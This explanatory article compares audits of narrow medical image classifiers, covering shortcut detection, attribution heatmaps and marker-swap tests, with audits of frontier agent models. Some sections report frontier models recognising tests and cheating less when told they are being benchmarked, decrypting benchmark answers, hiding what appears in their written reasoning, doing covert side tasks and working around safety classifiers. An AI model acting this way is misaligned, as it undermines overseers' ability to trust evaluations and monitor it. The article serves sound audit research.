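# What auditing small specialized AI models teaches about auditing frontier models

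## Narrow models, frontier models and what an audit looks for

An audit of an AI model checks whether the model behaves as intended and for acceptable reasons. Researchers have had some of their clearest successes auditing small models built for a single job, such as classifiers that read medical images. Regulators and outside researchers now want audits of far larger and more general systems, and the methods that worked on small models are an obvious place to start. But it is unclear how much of the earlier success came from the methods and how much from the models being easy to audit.

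All a chest X-ray classifier does is take one image and return a few scores, each an estimate of how likely it is that the patient has a particular disease, such as pneumonia. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, takes in text and images on almost any subject and can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running programs, searching the web and choosing its next step from the results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. An auditor of the classifier may ask why one X-ray got a high score for pneumonia, while an auditor of the agent may ask why it deleted a file in the third hour of a job, and whether it would have left the file alone if it had detected that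 someone was watching.

The X-ray classifier is a narrow model, meaning one built for a single task, with one kind of input and a short, fixed list of outputs. Developers train general models on broad data, and people can use them for many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. Many models are neither narrow nor frontier, such as older general models and general models that a company has adapted to one specialty.

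Brundage and colleagues also use "audit" in a wider sense, in which auditors examine a whole company, including its board minutes and information security, and interview its staff. Interpretability methods help with only one part of that work, examining the model itself.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A model can do well on every accuracy test and still fail an audit. The usual cause is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

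Models that rely on shortcuts are nicknamed "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his questioners, whose posture and expression changed slightly as the taps approached the right number. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

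*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a modern case. The winning model in PASCAL VOC, an image recognition competition, often recognized boats by the water around them and trains by the rails. It recognized horses by a copyright watermark, because many of the horse photographs in the dataset, which came from Flickr, had one. Neither the organizers nor the contestants noticed this for years. Accuracy scores could not expose the model's reliance on the watermark, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and the watermark predicted horses in both.

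The watermark is clearly a bad way to recognize a horse. Using water to recognize a boat is less clearly wrong, because boats do tend to be on water and a person looking at a blurred photograph would use the same clue. But this reasoning fails when the boat is on a trailer, to use Samek and Müller's example. So to call a reason wrong, an auditor needs a view about what the model should do in cases that the training data did not cover. That view is usually firmer in medicine. Some models have detected COVID-19 partly from marks at the edge of an X-ray, and such a model may be no use at a hospital that marks its films differently.

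### Looking inside the model, or only at what it does

Interpretability is the study of how models arrive at their outputs. Some of this work tries to build models that people can understand from the start. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces other work to the question of why a model made one particular decision. A heatmap, a picture showing how much each part of an input contributed to one output, helps answer that sort of question. More recent work, called mechanistic interpretability, studies how a model solves a whole class of problems. It relies heavily on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes an input.

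White-box methods read or change a model's internals, including its activations and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed). Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. Pfungst used a black-box method when he fitted the horse with blinders and counted its right answers, which required no theory of what went on in its brain.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much access an auditor needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger tend to go undetected. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the flawed reasoning. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an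 auditor should have, partly because it ensures that what the auditor observes matches how the system behaves in practice. The two arguments are compatible, but the second assumes that a system behaves the same way whoever is querying it, which is a safe assumption for an X-ray classifier and a much less safe one for a frontier model.

### Five differences between the two audits

The table sets the two kinds of model side by side on the points that seem to matter most to an auditor.

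| | Chest X-ray classifier | Frontier model working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One kind of image | Text, images, files, web pages and the results of its own earlier actions |
| Outputs | A few scores from a fixed list | Open-ended text, code and actions |
| Right reasons | Radiologists can mostly state them in advance | For many tasks, nobody can |
| Training data | Often open to the auditor | Usually private, and enormous |
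| Could the model recognize or resist the audit? | No | It recognizes some tests and may act differently in them |

Nearly every image the classifier receives is a chest X-ray, so an auditor can collect a fair sample of its inputs, even though the number of grey images it could receive is astronomical. It is hard to see how anyone could collect a fair sample of the tasks people will give a frontier model, or of the web pages it will read while doing them.

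The outputs differ at least as much. The classifier's auditor has a handful of numbers to explain, while an agent produces a great deal of output, mostly text, including commands that a computer carries out. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other people's systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic used Claude to review. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a further incident because it left out the set of transcripts containing it. An agent's auditor therefore has to find the output that needs explaining before trying to explain it.

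It can also be hard to say what counts as a right reason for a frontier model's output. Radiologists know what pneumonia looks like and where in the image to look for it, so if a heatmap highlights a hospital's label in the corner, they can tell that the model is using a wrong reason. No comparable body of knowledge exists for many of the things frontier models do. Two good engineers may restructure the same program differently and for different reasons, and both may be right. People and models also solve problems in different ways even when they do equally well. Sharkey and colleagues note that image models rely more on texture than people do. A model may recognize an elephant by its hide, where a person would use its shape. It is not clear that this is a wrong reason, since the texture is a real feature of elephants.

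However, a model's narrowness alone does not determine whether auditors know how its task should be done. Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence is a narrow task, but Sharkey and colleagues cite it as one that humans cannot do, so there is no expert reasoning to compare the model's with. In radiology, by contrast, the profession had worked out most of the right reasons long before anyone trained a classifier. Frontier models also do some tasks whose right method every auditor knows, such as adding up a column of figures.

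Access to the training data matters because a shortcut depends on the data as much as on the model. An auditor who has the PASCAL VOC photographs can count how many of the horse pictures carry a watermark. Most academic evaluation used to be done on models whose data and parameters were open, but Casper and colleagues observe that some leading developers now keep most such details private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models. An auditor can't tell from that description whether some odd feature predicted the right answer during training.

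Even a promise of white-box access may not help, because writers on auditing disagree about what it includes. Brundage and colleagues' glossary includes training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says white-box access typically excludes it, and Casper and colleagues put data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and source code. An auditor could therefore have all of a model's weights but not the data needed to look for the watermark. This difference between narrow and frontier models probably has more to do with custom than with the models themselves, since a company that sells a medical classifier may also keep its data private.

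### When the model can recognize the test

The last row of the table has no real counterpart among narrow models. An X-ray classifier gives the same image the same score whether a doctor or an auditor submits it. Frontier models increasingly show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that they are being tested. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

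A model may have this awareness without mentioning it in anything it writes. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator use white-box tools to look for this awareness in transcripts of a behavioural audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal evidence tied the awareness to a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gave little indication of which way the awareness pushed the model's behaviour, or how far. An auditor needs to know both before deciding how much to discount a good result.

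*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made hardly any difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop that large would be enough to make a black-box audit badly misleading.

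A frontier model might also resist an audit, though the evidence on this is more about ability than conduct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, but no long-running deception.

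### Tool, procedure and track record

People who ask whether audit methods transfer from narrow models to frontier models may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean the tool, that is, whether the same algorithm runs on a larger model and produces something readable. This is partly an engineering question, and the answer isn't always yes. Sharkey and colleagues recall that it was hard to find attribution methods (the methods that produce heatmaps) that worked on larger networks. A tool can also run well but explain something of little interest. A heatmap explains one output. For the X-ray classifier, that output is the whole diagnosis, but for an agent it may be one word in a job of several hours.

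They may instead mean the procedure. An auditor forms a hypothesis about what the model relies on, changes that one thing, makes a control change for comparison, and then tries the model on data from an outside source, such as another hospital. This doesn't depend on a particular algorithm, and Pfungst used much of the same procedure to test a horse. Adding one line to a prompt and counting how often the model cheats is the same sort of intervention, although an auditor would also want to test an irrelevant line, to check that the content made the difference. The procedure requires an initial suspicion and outside data, which are hard to identify when the developer has trained on much of the public web and does not publish a list of its training data.

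If a method has found real faults in narrow models, how much more confident should anyone be when it finds nothing wrong with a frontier model? Researchers can measure a method's track record by planting faults in a model and counting how many it catches, but the count measures how well the method works on the models they used.

A method's algorithm, track record and procedure may not all carry over to a new kind of model. A heatmap algorithm may run on a language model without modification, but its successes in radiology are weak evidence of what it will miss there, because in radiology a doctor who knew what a lung looks like was on hand. In other cases, an auditor may have to abandon the algorithm but keep the procedure. The track record is hard to interpret because a typical X-ray classifier is easy to audit on all five points at once, so a method's success on such a classifier doesn't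 by itself show which of the five the method needed.

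## Heatmaps and image swaps in the audit of COVID-19 X-ray models

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021) and concluded that most of their performance came from shortcuts.

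The audit began with an external test, which uses data from a source that supplied none of the training data. The auditors then used heatmaps, generated images and manual edits to look for the cause of the results.

### How gradients produce a heatmap

An image classifier receives an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score rises when only that pixel gets slightly brighter. Computing it requires the model's weights, so this is a white-box method. It takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every pixel.

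The simplest attribution method multiplies each input by its gradient:

contribution of input i = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of the input and F is the model's score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this to the way people debug linear models, by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. Suppose a toy classifier has only two inputs. One measures how cloudy the lungs are, and the other measures how closely the lettering in the corner resembles the lettering on COVID-positive films:

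score = 1·lung + 3·marker

For a film with lung at 0.6 and marker at 0.5, the score is 2.1. The gradients are the coefficients, 1 and 3, so the lung contributes 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 and the marker contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. More than two thirds of the score comes from the marker's lettering, which should worry an auditor. A heatmap shows the result of the same calculation for each pixel as a colour.

Real networks are not linear, and the simple product can fail badly for them. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so the product is also 0, even though the output depends only on that input. The same could happen in an X-ray classifier if the lettering had already pushed the score as high as it could go. A slight change to the lettering would then not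 change the score, and the lettering would appear dark on the heatmap.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. The method moves from the baseline to the real image in small steps and averages the gradients it finds on the way:

contribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

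In this formula, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the contributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. The method takes about 20 to 300 gradient computations per image, while the simple product takes one.

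The heatmap depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For the toy classifier, a baseline of zero again gives contributions of 0.6 for the lung and 1.5 for the marker. If the baseline is instead a film with lung at 0.2 and marker at 0.5, the contributions become 0.4 and 0, and the marker vanishes from the heatmap though the classifier hasn't changed. Both results are correct, but for different comparisons. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used a variant called Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, and chose COVID-negative films from the training data as those baselines. Their heatmaps therefore show what made a film score differently from ordinary negative films, which is a sensible comparison for finding a shortcut. The heatmaps changed little when the auditors used films from another dataset as baselines.

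Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on choices of this sort. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that most attribution methods do not measure causal effects without further assumptions. An auditor has to change the lettering to learn how that would affect the classifier's output.

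### The drop on outside data

The auditors could not download the published models because researchers had mostly released instructions for making the models rather than the models themselves. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built one representative model, varied it slightly, and ended up auditing hundreds. The main design was DenseNet-121, an image-recognition network that several of the published COVID-19 models also used. The auditors trained it first on everyday photographs and then on X-rays from one of two datasets.

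| Dataset | COVID-19 status | Source | Radiographs | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Negative | One US hospital, the NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| I | Positive | Figures in scientific papers, and websites | 408 | 262 |
| II | Negative | One hospital in Valencia, Spain | 96,270 | 63,939 |
| II | Positive | Several hospitals in the same region | 1,596 | 1,015 |

These are the collection sizes before the auditors removed unsuitable films, such as side views. Dataset I imitated the data used for the published models. Its positive and negative films came from separate sources, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as lettering or cropping, predicted the label perfectly. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer case, since all its films came from one region and one research team had published them.

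The auditors measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive film a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Models trained on Dataset I did very well on new films from Dataset I but lost about half of their predictive performance on films from Dataset II, presumably measured as the margin above 0.5. Models trained on Dataset II also did well on new films from their own dataset and poorly on films from the other. This surprised the auditors, who had expected Dataset II's single region to prevent this drop.

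The auditors tested the most likely explanations for this drop. Two simpler models did no better on outside data, which suggests that the network's capacity to pick up quirks a simpler one would ignore was not the cause. The auditors also checked whether the two datasets defined a positive case differently. Films taken from scientific papers probably show obvious disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The auditors therefore relabelled the Valencia films, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and they concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation.

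### What the heatmaps and generated images showed

Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources. The heatmaps also highlighted arrows and other annotations, which occurred only in the collection taken from papers and websites. In one positive film the brightest regions were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm was highlighted. Radiologists do not routinely use the diaphragm, the outline of the heart or the edges of the image to look for COVID-19, so the auditors attributed the models' reliance on them to differences in how hospitals position patients and take the picture.

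A highlighted lung is harder to interpret, because the heatmap looks much the same whether the model is responding to diseased tissue or to a difference in brightness between two X-ray machines that shows up in the lungs.

The auditors then trained generative networks to turn negative films into films that could pass for positive ones, and the reverse. One network altered the images while another learned to tell altered images from real ones, and each improved in response to the other. The auditors also trained a network to recover the original film from the altered one, which discouraged unnecessary changes. Comparing a film before and after alteration shows which features separate the two groups. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed laterality markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders.

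On their own, these images show more about the data than about the classifier, because the auditors trained the generative networks to imitate the two groups of films. The auditors therefore also ran the classifier on the altered films, and it reliably assigned them to the opposite class. This means the changes included enough of what the classifier relied on to change its prediction. But the networks had altered both the cloudiness of the lungs and the lettering, so this test doesn't show how much the classifier relied on each.

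### Swapping the markers

To test one feature at a time, the auditors edited films by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative film and measured how the model's output changed. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, because pasting anything into an X-ray makes it slightly unnatural, and a model may respond to that alone.

In the pair for which the paper prints figures, the positive film's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280, and the negative film's rose by 13.85, which multiplies them by about a million. These changes are less dramatic than they sound, since neural networks often give extreme outputs and whether a diagnosis flips also depends on the film's starting score. The comparison with 1,000 random patches is more informative. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the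 marker did, and the reported p-value implies that only four raised the negative film's score more than the marker did.

The heatmaps also highlighted shoulders, which tended to be at the top of COVID-positive films and slightly lower in negative ones. When the auditors moved the shoulders in a negative film to the top corners, the model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. Only about four in 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

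The marker swap seems to me the most convincing step in the audit. Scores fell when the positive film received the negative film's marker and rose in the reverse case, and disturbing the image would not obviously produce that pattern by itself. The random patch is arguably a weak control for a marker, because lettering is bright and sharp-edged while most of an X-ray is neither. Exchanging markers between two positive films would be a stricter control. The swap could also test only features that someone can cut out and paste.

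### What interpretability added to the external test

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee argue that an external test is not enough, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. For example, if men made up more of the positive cases than of the negative ones at both hospitals, a model that could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray would gain accuracy at both without detecting any disease. The auditors trained networks to predict sex, and also whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front, and these networks still did well on the external data. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets. Disease therefore probably explained only part of the half of the performance that survived the external test, so the auditors conclude that it explained a minority of the total.

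That conclusion is reasonable, but it is an estimate by subtraction that assumes shortcuts caused the whole drop. The auditors did not measure how much of the remainder came from sex or positioning.

The drop in performance had already shown that something was wrong, and the auditors could have reached the general diagnosis without heatmaps too. Anyone who read how Dataset I was assembled could see that its sources and labels matched perfectly. The auditors' main advice, that each hospital should supply both positive and negative films, follows from that fact alone. Averaging all the films in each collection, which involves no model, also shows the differences in markers and borders.

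But neither the drop nor the averages could show which differences the model relied on. The heatmaps narrowed a long list of possible differences to a few that the auditors could test by hand, and the swap test then confirmed two of them. Narrowing the list matters most for shortcuts that work everywhere, because they cause no drop that would alert the auditors. A better-designed external test, such as one that balances the sexes, could catch those shortcuts, but only if the auditor already knew what to balance. Heatmaps can help identify what to balance when the shortcut has a location in the image, but they probably wouldn't help much with sex, which may affect the whole film.

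The narrow task also made the audit much easier. Radiologists could immediately dismiss the markers as irrelevant, and because chest X-rays share a standard layout, the auditors could paste a marker from one image into another and the result would still look like an X-ray.

Some developers now use heatmaps during training, to correct a model before anyone audits it. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, penalize a chest X-ray classifier whenever its heatmap is stronger outside the lungs than inside them. Combining this penalty with a second one, for relying too heavily on shape, texture or brightness alone, raised a DenseNet-121's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.899 to 0.931. The training and test images came from the same multi-source collection, so the higher score does not rule out shortcuts.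 Training a model to produce heatmaps centred on the lungs also makes those heatmaps much weaker evidence, for an auditor, that the model is detecting disease.

### Physicians and generated images of skin lesions

Many features of a skin lesion have no separate location. A mole's colour, its pattern of pigment and its number of colours all occupy the same pixels, and the lighting affects the entire photograph. A heatmap that highlights the mole can't show which of these mattered. DeGrave and Janizek took up this problem with a larger team that included dermatologists. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, used counterfactual images, which are versions of an image altered just enough to change the model's output. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging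 generative AI*, appeared in December 2023.

They audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. For each classifier, they trained generative networks to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one it called malignant. Unlike the networks in the COVID-19 audit, these learned from the classifier's own output, and the training discouraged changes that did not affect that output. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of images without knowing which version was which. They picked the version that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

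Darker pigment in the lesion, a sign dermatologists also use, was the most common difference for every classifier. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns or a bluish-white veil over the lesion, both recognized signs of melanoma. But the dermatologists also recorded many differences in the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness. One classifier scored pinker photographs as more benign, while another scored them as more malignant.

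The auditors checked the effect of pinkness directly, in a counterpart to the marker swap. They used a computer to shift the colour of all 20,260 images in one dataset, and the classifiers' outputs moved in the directions the generated images had suggested, by as much as 0.17 for one classifier. They had no reliable way to test most of the other features like this, because nobody can yet add an irregular pigment pattern to a photograph without changing anything else. For those features, the evidence depends on the generative networks having changed only what mattered to the classifier.

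It was also harder to tell which reasons were wrong than in the COVID-19 audit. Hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is, and brown spots on the surrounding skin may reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. Roxana Daneshjou, the study's senior author at Stanford, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might link hair to melanoma because many melanomas in its training data happened to be on hairy skin. However, in the close-up images taken with a dermatologist's magnifier, hair was usually associated with the benign version, so her example fits only some of the results.

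Agreement with the experts also did not guarantee accuracy. The app Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers detected melanoma better. An auditor who chose the model whose reasoning looked most familiar would not have chosen the most accurate one.

The dermatologists found one serious problem without being told to look for it. The malignant versions tended to have darker surrounding skin, most of all for a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. The generated images could not separate dark skin from poor lighting, but a classifier that responds to either may do worse on patients with dark skin. The auditors acknowledge that their method can only find differences that a dermatologist can notice and describe.

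### When the shortcut is the machine

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light, which lets doctors map blood and its oxygen content. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model could identify which machine had made an image, even when the machines were of the same type. The study used images from two machines of the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries.

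The models identified the machine perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, even after the researchers had corrected the images for broken sensors, noise and other known faults. When given all the wavelengths of light, a model reached an AUROC of 0.98 from a 3 by 3 millimetre patch of tissue, about 1% of the image. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77. A model could therefore use an easy clue, the machine, or a difficult one, the signs of disease, and whether the easy clue helped depended on the training data.

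To test this, Bender and colleagues selected training sets in which the machine and the disease were correlated to different degrees. With no correlation, the disease classifier performed about equally well on images from both machines. Bias was evident at a correlation of 0.25, and at a perfect correlation the classifier's predictions depended on the machine alone. A classifier trained at an intermediate correlation did well on test data with the same correlation and steadily worse as the correlation in the test data weakened and then reversed. Like the marker swap, this method can test for a shortcut, but it also works for shortcuts that nobody can cut out of an image, because it changes the correlation and leaves the images as they are.

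With no correlation, the heatmaps also centred on the tissue where the disease should show. As the correlation grew, they moved towards noisy regions, including the area above the skin, and at the strongest correlation they traced an arc-shaped pattern of electronic noise. But the researchers averaged these heatmaps over many images and compared them with those of a model they had trained without the shortcut. An auditor who receives only one finished classifier has no such model and might not notice a modest shift.

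The classifier trained without any correlation still encoded information about the machine in its early layers, but this had no significant effect on how it treated images from the two machines. A model can therefore encode which machine made an image without using that information in its diagnosis, so an auditor who finds the information still has to test whether the diagnosis depends on it.

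## Whether explanations reveal a fault nobody suspected

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had good reason to suspect the COVID-19 models before making any heatmaps, because the models' performance had dropped on outside data. Many auditors start without such a hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To test whether explanations would help her, they deliberately trained image classifiers to have faults, so they could score each kind of explanation against a known answer.

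### Planting the fault

They used X-rays of children's hands, which the models sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees, which the models graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they tied one of three artefacts to one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They trained a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a larger standard one, each from five random starting points.

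A network may ignore an artefact in its training data, so they also needed to check that the fault had taken hold. Their spurious score is a conditional probability:

spurious score = P(model predicts the tagged class once the tag is added | it predicted another class before)

Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", then switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty" when someone pastes the tag on. Its score is 180/200 = 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on an artefact if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts.

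The score requires only the model's outputs, so anyone who already suspects the tag can paste it onto a few hundred images and measure its effect on them without any explanation method. Explanations are therefore most useful to an auditor who doesn't suspect the tag.

### Heatmaps of faulty and normal models

The experiment covered four ways of making heatmaps: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). It compared the heatmaps using S, a standard index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

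Let E(f, x) be the heatmap for model f on image x. The faulty model is f_s and the normal one f_n, while x_s is an image with the artefact and x_n one without it. G is an ideal heatmap that highlights the artefact alone. The three measures are then:

- Known-signal detection, S(E(f_s, x_s), G). A high value means that the faulty model's heatmap picks out the artefact when the artefact is in the image.
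- Cause for concern, S(E(f_s, x_n), E(f_n, x_n)). A high value means that the two models' heatmaps look alike on clean images, so nothing would alert an auditor who had only clean images.
- False alarm, S(E(f_n, x_s), E(f_s, x_s)). A high value means that the normal model's heatmap looks like the faulty one's. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with G directly.

These are the scores for integrated gradients:

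| Artefact and images | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hands | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Tag, knees | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Blur, hands | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 | not given |
| Blur, knees | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 | not given |
| Blur, dogs | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 | not given |

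The heatmaps of faulty models did pick out the tag, and results for the stripe were similar. Guided backpropagation did this best, scoring 0.81 for hands, 0.76 for knees and 0.88 for dogs. No method scored above 0.35 for the blur, so heatmaps were little help in confirming that fault, even for someone looking for it.

The false alarms are more troubling. On the dog photographs, an auditor using either of two heatmaps would have wrongly concluded that the normal model relied on the tag. The first heatmap matched the tag at 0.77 for the normal model and 0.79 for the model that did rely on it. The second, the plain gradient, matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

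The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. They are low for three of the four methods, which should mean that the faulty model's heatmaps differ noticeably from the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. They are probably right, but for two reasons the measure doesn't capture. An auditor usually has no second model to compare with, and heatmaps vary a good deal even between models with no planted difference. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained the same network twice on the same chest X-rays. The similarity between the two sets of heatmaps was below 0.5 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, so a score of 0.35 may be largely ordinary variation.

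The measure also assumes that the auditor has no images containing the artefact. That is a strong assumption for hospital tags, because an auditor would see them in any reasonable sample of films from the hospital that uses them.

### Concept scores and influential training images

A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on something the auditor has named, such as the wrist. In TCAV, the method Adebayo and colleagues tested, the auditor collects images that show the concept and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations from those of other images. The classifier's weights give a direction, v, in activation space. The class's sensitivity to the concept is the dot product of v and the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. It is positive if moving the activations slightly along v raises the class score.

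For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the joints and bones that a radiologist inspects to judge age, plus the artefacts. When the researchers tested for the tag or the stripe by name, the faulty models' scores were clearly different. Testing for the blur did not detect it. Scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ statistically significantly between faulty and normal models, so the wrist and finger scores did not reveal that the predictions depended on something else. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than heatmaps.

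An algorithm can propose candidate concepts by cutting images into segments, so that nobody has to name a concept first. Adebayo and colleagues also tried this, but the algorithm isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it did not work for the stripe or the blur.

The last kind of explanation ranks the training images by influence, an estimate of how much the model's error on one test image would change if a given training image counted for more. Because these estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, the researchers computed them on a simpler model trained to imitate the network. Tagged training images rose to the top of the ranking for a faulty model, but only if the auditor chose a tagged test image. A common quality check on such rankings measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share was higher when the model was faulty,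 which could make an unsuspecting auditor more confident in the model.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants in advance that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

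| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. All three types of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Showing people influential training images also lowered the normal model's rating, so these images seem to have made people more cautious in general. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. The warning alone did not lower the rating, as people who saw only predictions still gave the faulty model a 4.

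The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that explanations could confirm a visible fault someone already suspected. They did not help people find faults they had no reason to suspect. Even a deliberate search mostly missed the blur, and heatmaps also pointed to faults that were not there.

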